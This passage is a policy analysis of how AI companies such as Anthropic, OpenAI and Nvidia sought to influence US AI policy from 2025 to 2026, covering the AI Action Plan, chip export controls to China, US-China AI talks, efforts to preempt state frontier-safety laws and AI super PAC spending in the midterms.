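Anthropic asked in March for national security tests designed "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the White House's plan used the same words in July. OpenAI wanted officials to check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", and the plan refers to "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence". Officials could have copied this wording from the companies' letters, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, because everyone who replied to the government's request for information had to agree that their text might be reused "without attribution". The phrases are also common in Washington, and many others supported the ideas behind them.

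Other commenters made most of the safety requests that Anthropic made. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the comments, including 721 on security, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. Most of the export-control recommendations called for stronger or more effective controls. Commenters asked for security standards at frontier laboratories, a well-funded federal team to test models, and chips that reveal their location. Just Security's survey of the submissions found the same overlap among think tanks. The Center for Data Innovation, for instance, wanted the administration to "preserve but refocus" the AI Safety Institute.

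Officials also had views of their own before any comments arrived. Their request for information listed export controls, security against attacks on models and the explainability of models' outputs, and the government had already signed testing agreements with developers. A company that asked for something officials were planning anyway would therefore look influential when it happened.

Companies know this and can choose their requests accordingly. OpenAI opened its letter with a sentence from Trump's January order and later quoted Vice President Vance. Google also quoted both men. Anthropic credited Trump's first term with starting the chip restrictions it wanted him to tighten. *AI Action Plan Responses*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, noted that all three echoed the administration's goal of dominance, OpenAI most aggressively. The better a company guesses what officials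 want, the less we can infer about its power from its success rate, because it may have left out the request it cared about most. That could be why Anthropic barely mentioned loss of control, although the company hasn't given its reasons.

Research on federal rules gives reasons for caution about both crediting and dismissing developers' influence on the plan. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment mainly to protect itself in court. The paper also repeats the scholar Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. These findings apply imperfectly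 to the action plan, because an agency writing a binding rule must consider the comments it receives, whereas the White House could ignore any of the letters it received.

Several teams have studied the comments, but none can settle who influenced whom. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort all 10,068 comments by type of author and outlook on AI. In a preliminary comparison, its labels matched those of GPT-4 Turbo about 99% of the time for author type and 85% for outlook. After discarding 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. They also read 45 submissions closely. They found that industry largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic a "notable exception". The study came out in June 2025, a month before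 the plan, so it does not show which recommendations the plan took up.

Two comparisons do include the plan. IAPP read 755 comments from organisations, slightly more than IFP did, because the two used different criteria for what counted as an organisation. It found that the White House had reflected common requests for training, energy and cooperation with industry, but had left out copyright, privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI, which were also popular subjects. The plan made the campaign against "woke AI" a priority, although only a few of the organisations had done so.

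Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They concluded that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gives less attention to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. This is the most direct evidence that the White House and the companies were thinking about the same things, but it doesn't show that they took the same positions. Topic modelling would group a letter demanding mandatory tests with a letter opposing them, and Anthropic's unsuccessful requests look much like its successful ones.

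Tran and colleagues examined whether companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical information that nobody else can supply. They analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. So the companies probably didn't get their recommendations adopted through the amount of evidence in their comments. They may still have persuaded officials in meetings and telephone calls, which an analysis of public comments would miss.

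The survival of the testing centre is the strongest candidate for a case where developers influenced the plan. When Anthropic asked the government to preserve the centre in March 2025, Trump officials were reportedly preparing to gut it (Tech Brew, 2025). If that report was right, Anthropic was asking for something it could not count on getting. By July, the White House had given the centre a role in more than a dozen recommendations. OpenAI and several think tanks had also wanted to keep it in some form, and Google had asked for the same kind of work from NIST, so the outcome can't be credited to any one company. The companies' agreement probably helped, because voluntary testing needs willing developers and the letters showed officials that three of the largest were willing.

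## How does competition with China affect which proposals are adopted?

All three developers presented their 2025 requests as ways to keep America ahead in AI, although they asked for quite different things. They could do this because the rivalry with China supports two arguments about safety that often conflict.

According to the *speed argument*, safety rules slow developers down, and China will catch up if American developers have to file reports, wait for tests or hold back finished models while Chinese developers don't. According to the *protection argument*, some safety measures keep the United States ahead. A developer that guards its model weights well is less likely to lose them to Chinese spies, and limits on chip exports restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

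The same people often cite competition with China both to oppose rules that could slow American companies and to support measures that protect American technology. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that state laws would help China by burdening American companies, but it also asked for intelligence about hackers and for security mechanisms in chips. President Trump cited the lead over China when he postponed an order on frontier models in May 2026, yet his 2025 action plan called for high-security data centres and tougher export enforcement.

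The argument that safety rules slow US developers down depends on how much time each rule takes. The reporting duty that Trump revoked would have required too few hours of paperwork to put them behind China. A power to hold back finished models for months could delay them far more. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers have fewer rules to follow, but The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) points out that China enforces strict laws on AI content and data. Chinese developers therefore spend time on compliance too, for example with censorship rules.

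The argument for measures that protect American AI from China depends on whether they work. Better security at American laboratories can hardly help China. Export controls on chips are more debatable, because they give China more reason to make its own.

Chip exports are still the best test of how much the rivalry affects policy. Limits on sales to China don't slow any American AI developer, so officials have little reason to oppose them under the speed argument and a strong reason to tighten them under the protection argument. If officials based policy on the protection argument, the controls should have become stricter as models improved. Instead, officials loosened them several times before tightening them in November 2026.

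### What Anthropic and Nvidia wanted

In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on the H20 chip and on chip orders from third countries. Frontier models need huge numbers of chips, so in Anthropic's view, restricting chips limits what Chinese developers can build.

Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argued that selling would help the United States beat China, because Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American suppliers, whereas a ban leaves the market to Chinese chipmakers and helps pay for their improvement. China hawks in Washington replied that the purpose of a ban was to deny Chinese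 laboratories computing power.

Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from Chinese customers, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would buy the chips. But their disagreement is also substantive, because "winning" can mean having the best models or having the most customers. A government that wants the best models should restrict chip sales that a government focused on customers would allow.

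### How officials loosened the controls

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with different licensing terms for advanced chips, and added controls on some model weights. Officials wanted the rule to apply worldwide because a Chinese company could otherwise get chips through a third country, or rent time on them there.

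In May 2025 BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. Anthropic's request to tighten one of the rule's exemptions was therefore *not taken up*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American partners and allies had protested against the rule. BIS had no finished replacement, and the unenforced rule stayed on the books for another 18 months.

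Anthropic was briefly more successful in seeking restrictions on the H20 chip. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025, a month after the company's letter, but in July the administration decided to let sales resume.

The next decision went further because it covered the H200, a much more powerful chip. After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the change followed months of lobbying by Huang.

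The government also took a share by charging a 25% tariff on the chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that customs could collect it. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff may discourage a few purchases, but it doesn't make the chips that reach Chinese laboratories any less useful.

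Officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

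### Beijing's part in keeping the chips out

The records mark those 879,000 chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was largely on the Chinese side. Beijing restricted imports of the chip because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

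Estimates of how many chips had arrived by November vary. Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At the 2025 price of Nvidia's similar H100, roughly $23,500, that would pay for about 100,000 chips. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with those sales unless Nvidia recorded most of the revenue in other quarters.

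Beijing's reluctance is a problem for Huang's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government saw the same possibility and acted to prevent it. It is also a problem for the hawks, who considered the chips decisive, since Beijing apparently thought it could do without them.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether sales might resume.

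### The rule of November 2026

Two days later, a new BIS rule took effect. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing performance, across a data centre's chips, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several linked sites. Those already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

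Because it is doubtful whether export law covers remote use, BIS regulates the chips themselves, according to who will eventually use them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

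Anthropic had asked for measures against leakage through third countries 20 months earlier. It wanted a tighter version of the Biden rule. The government has now pursued much the same aim with a different rule, so the grade is *done by other means*.

| Date | Decision | Effect on controls | Closer to the wishes of |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Anthropic |
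| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | Administration lets H20 sales resume | Looser | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | Government considers H200 sales case by case | Looser | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter | Anthropic |

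In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the November rule with the protection argument, saying that companies must not be able to get around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) But Chinese companies could rent foreign computing power long before November 2026, so this argument doesn't explain the timing.

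Huang's fall may have influenced the chip export rule. He resigned about a week before the rule took effect, after The New York Times reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign of how the affair was influencing policy.

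But it also called the rule "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have drafted something so technical in a few days. The scandal more likely affected the rule's timing than its content. Morrison Foerster mentions another pressure: Congress was expected to examine the administration's chip policy closely soon.

BIS also stated in the press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually say that someone else wrote their regulations. Since the head of BIS had reportedly been hurrying H200 approvals, the wording suggests that other officials had taken over at least this part of chip policy.

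### Copying by distillation

Distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, seems ideal for the protection argument. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so a developer that wants the government to stop distillation can cite both safety and competition with China.

American officials have accused China of copying AI technology in this way, and China denies it, according to The Straits Times. But there is little evidence so far that the accusation has led to a safety measure. The November rule covers chips and the data centres that house them, not the questions that foreign users put to an American model. The rule also repealed the controls on model weights, a possible defence against more direct copying, although BIS had never enforced them.

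The 2025 action plan contains better examples of competition with China helping a request. OpenAI asked officials to check foreign models for back doors, and Anthropic asked intelligence agencies to prioritize gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects. The White House adopted both measures as requested, and neither required anything of American developers.

### Talking to China

Cooperation between the US and China could also improve safety. If both governments accepted the same restraint, neither would fall behind the other because of it, and the argument that the US must move quickly to stay ahead of China would be much weaker.

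Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The subject came up again when Xi visited Washington in September. On September 23, the day before the leaders met at the White House, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg (2026) describes their proposals in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile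 with the industry's usual claim that no company can risk slowing down.

Trump publicly opposed new rules. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI development should always remain under human control. Xi had reason to sound responsible, since one of his main requests that week was looser chip controls.

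The administration was more flexible in private. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

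The channel resembles the last part of Amodei's proposal, but it covers two countries instead of the world and has no verification system, so the outcome is *adopted in weaker form*. His speech can't have prompted the channel, because Bessent raised the idea with Chinese officials before Amodei addressed the Security Council. Amodei may have made the same suggestion privately, or the officials may have thought of it themselves, since hotlines between nuclear powers are an old idea.

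On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which did not specify them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is similar to Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon, where it objected to fully automated killing. However, "involved" could include an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it.

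These talks have produced more than the May meeting did, but none of the reported results would delay a model's release in either country. The reported results don't include a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or a way for either country to check what the other does.

### Does the rivalry decide outcomes or justify them?

The best evidence that competition with China decides which proposals are adopted is what officials have refused. They have rejected or abandoned requirements that might slow American developers, while accepting security measures, voluntary tests and a channel for warnings. Even when they were most cooperative with China, they agreed only to things that would not slow American companies. This pattern fits a belief that slowing down would help China, but it also fits a general dislike of regulation. Trump's officials have cut rules in many fields where China is no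 threat.

The history of chip controls also offers some support. Since October 2022, two presidents of different parties have restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter limits despite the reversals. By contrast, Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office. When Trump allowed H200 sales to China, he kept a licence requirement and a list of approved buyers. In November 2026 his officials tightened the controls just before he met Xi, who wanted them loosened. That timing suggests they cared about more than good relations and trade.

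The case against is stronger for particular decisions. Officials restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and the rivalry with China can't have changed much in three months. Six months later, they cleared the way for sales of a far better chip in return for a 25% tariff. A government that regarded these chips as a serious danger would not normally allow their sale in return for a tariff. It might if it accepted Huang's view that sales keep China dependent, but then it is odd that officials later made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the same American chips abroad.

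Trade bargaining explains at least one decision better than either argument does. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, which closed an obvious loophole. That November it suspended the change for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) then prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, the same month the US-China trade truce expires. Under the protection argument, the loophole should be closed at once, so officials probably held the measure back as part of the truce.

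Competition with China therefore seems to limit which proposals officials will consider, but not to determine which of those they adopt. A proposal that would plainly slow American developers has little chance. Officials can defend almost any position on the other proposals as a way to beat China, so a better guide to the outcome is which American company would lose money. Nobody in the United States loses money when the government looks for back doors in Chinese models, and the White House adopted that request without visible opposition. Chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and for most of 2025 and 2026 Nvidia got its way. Officials issued the November rule in the week after Nvidia lost its best lobbyist.

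## How does industry lobby the executive branch over safety laws already enacted?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Parts of the AI industry have responded by asking the federal government for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. OpenAI and Google both requested it in their letters on the 2025 action plan. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to work against state AI laws, but a year later the three frontier statutes were still law.

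### What the three states require

Governors signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The three laws share a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to the largest developers and deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties or that escapes its developer's control.

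| Law | Main duties for large developers | Position of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed the bill; OpenAI later praised the law |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | OpenAI praised the final law; a political group funded by Anthropic supported its co-author |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit by an independent outside body | Both supported the bill |

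*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". In Illinois, the trade group TechNet told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. OpenAI and Anthropic broke with the rest of the technology lobby. The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

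Legislators amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The changes clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. The audits begin in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

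### The order of December 2025

In *Executive Order 14365*, Trump objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A president can't repeal a state law, so he gave federal bodies tasks that might weaken existing laws or discourage new ones. Summaries by Tech Policy Press and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, describe most of them:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
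- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that replaces conflicting state rules.
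- White House advisers would recommend a federal law to preempt state ones.

The FCC's task is the most direct threat to the three frontier laws, because they mostly require developers to disclose information. The FTC's task hardly affects them, because a developer can publish a safety plan or report an accident without changing its model's answers.

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. In a letter, the Republican representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy also targeted the RAISE Act, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. Trump planned some exceptions to the federal law he wanted. Fierce Network's list of them includes child safety, state governments' own use of AI, and data centres, but not frontier safety.

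Industry groups had approached the FCC before Trump signed the order. In September 2025, the commission asked whether state AI laws were an obstacle, as part of an inquiry about laying cables. Companies urged it to say they were and to preempt them under section 253 of the Communications Act, PYMNTS reported. That section targets state barriers to telecommunications services, and a duty to report AI accidents is at most remotely connected to such barriers. Twenty-four state attorneys general opposed the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

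The administration's other legal arguments against state frontier AI laws are not much stronger. Federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, but Trump has left few binding federal rules on frontier models for state laws to conflict with. The Justice Department could instead argue that the states are interfering with interstate trade. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

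### What the agencies had done by late 2026

The attorney general created the task force in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On April 24 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging the Colorado law. This was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional harm to racial and other groups but exempts some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

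No court ruled on that argument before Colorado changed its law. The judge paused the case at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state, because legislators seemed likely to rewrite the law before it took effect. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the new version does not require bias audits and omits the diversity provision the department had challenged.

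The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado, but it may not deserve much of the credit. Polis had been urging legislators to revise the law for two years, and xAI had sued first. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, also notes that the Justice Department's announcement didn't mention the new task force. The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, and its argument about discrimination would not work against them.

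The FTC missed its March 11 deadline and published a draft statement in July, arguing that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the commission used as its example. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the commission cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

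Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had missed the deadline for both its list of onerous laws and the funding conditions. The delay also held up the FCC, which did not have to consider a disclosure standard until 90 days after Commerce identified the laws.

The funding at stake comes from a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband to places without it. About $21 billion was left over after states had planned their construction, and Trump wanted the Commerce Department to withhold it from states with onerous AI laws. In September 2026 officials said that some of the money would go to homes and businesses still without service, but that further guidance wasn't imminent (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month the states were still waiting, and senators of both parties were pressing for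 an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

Officials have nevertheless used the broadband money as a threat. In Louisiana, AI bills stalled after the White House warned that the state could lose its funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Without published conditions, legislators can't tell which bills would cost their state its share, so the safest course is to drop anything the White House dislikes. Axios also reported that White House officials called legislators in Republican states about bills the officials wanted changed.

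This pressure has had less effect on Democratic states. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order, and federal officials still approved its broadband construction plan by early September. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

The president took up OpenAI's and Google's request for preemption, and agencies worked on it for a year, but they did not displace any of the three laws. The grade is *adopted in weaker form*.

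### Asking Congress for help

Only Congress can settle the matter, and the White House has tried to persuade it. In March 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered, a four-page document that Axios called more a list of priorities than a plan. In June, it offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, AI imitations of real people and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free speech groups objected.

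On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The time limit matters because a permanent ban on state laws would remove much of the pressure on Congress to write a good federal law.

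### OpenAI's national standard and Anthropic's condition

OpenAI's position has softened since March 2025, when it asked for protection from state laws on frontier model security. In July 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), praised all three states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and did not use the word "preemption". He called their approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states can create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another.

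But Lehane still called for a "single national frontier safety regime" that drew on the state laws, with federal experts testing the most advanced models and developers undergoing independent audits. He didn't want states to conduct highly technical reviews or handle major national security risks, and he warned against "chaos at the state level". He also thought many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft deserved support.

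Anthropic wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Those measures include independent evaluation of models, risk reports every six months and penalties that grow with a company's revenue. Even then, the company said, Congress should displace only state rules on the functions it has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under other state laws. Anthropic repeated the condition to Congress on June 10, as Trump was urging legislators to override state rules, according to The American Bazaar.

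The two companies agree on much of what a federal law should contain, but they differ on how to respond to a weak one. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans but not to hire auditors, and barred states from asking for more, Illinois could no longer require audits. Anthropic's condition rules out such a deal, and is so strict that, with this Congress, it has amounted to opposing preemption. Lehane wrote that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect, which leaves OpenAI room to accept the deal.

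In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A broad federal law could give developers a defence against future cases of this kind. Anthropic's version would let states keep their ordinary laws on deception and harm.

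The White House pursued preemption through its agencies before any strong federal law existed, so Anthropic's condition is graded *not taken up*.

### Rival political groups in the 2026 midterms

Because preemption depends on Congress, both sides also spent heavily on congressional elections, mainly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

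Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million. Public First, the main rival, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm.

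Spending totals vary with the counting method. The writer Molly White's tracker shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counted $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety groups and from populist groups hostile to AI companies' power. The industry's side spent less, although Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left at the end.

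The most expensive contest was directly about a state law, the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who co-authored it, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that politicians who write state AI laws could face expensive campaigns against them, but it hadn't secured a nominee who opposed such laws. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

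In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. It spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in the House. Most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans supported by either network were defeated. A high overall win rate would not mean much either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined a cryptocurrency network that boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. The network had won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election money into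 safe seats.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the election and take control in January 2027, so a preemption law will need their votes as well as Trump's signature. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What spending data can't show

Campaign spending is the most visible form of influence, but it is a poor measure of pressure on the executive branch because the midterms chose members of Congress, not the officials at Commerce or Justice who carry out Trump's order. Registered lobbying is more relevant, but each company's quarterly report gives a single total for all its federal lobbying. Nvidia's total doesn't show how much it spent lobbying on chip exports, and Meta's doesn't show how much it spent on state AI laws rather than privacy or copyright.

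The source of the money can also be hard to identify. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his donations personally, so the company can truthfully say that it supported SB 315 even though he funded a campaign against a co-author of the RAISE Act. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says violates disclosure rules. The phone calls that came before Trump postponed an order on frontier models in May 2026 would not show up as spending.

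*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to concentrate on some problems and neglect others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. Spending reports capture little of this apart from the advocacy. The study is small and records what experts believed before the super PACs existed. It can't establish that any of these methods changed a particular decision.

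### Who is capturing whom?

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Each side accuses the other of it.

Critics of safety laws, including the investors behind Leading the Future, argue that regulation entrenches the companies that are already ahead. Large developers have lawyers and safety teams, while a start-up would have to divert money from its product to comply. On this view, Anthropic asks for rules because it can afford to comply with them. It also gains commercially if customers and officials come to see its safety practices as the standard.

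Supporters reply that the laws apply only to very large developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company only if it trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that trained such a model but had $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for large rivals, because a company that already publishes detailed risk reports would have little extra to do, while a competitor that doesn't would have to start publishing them.

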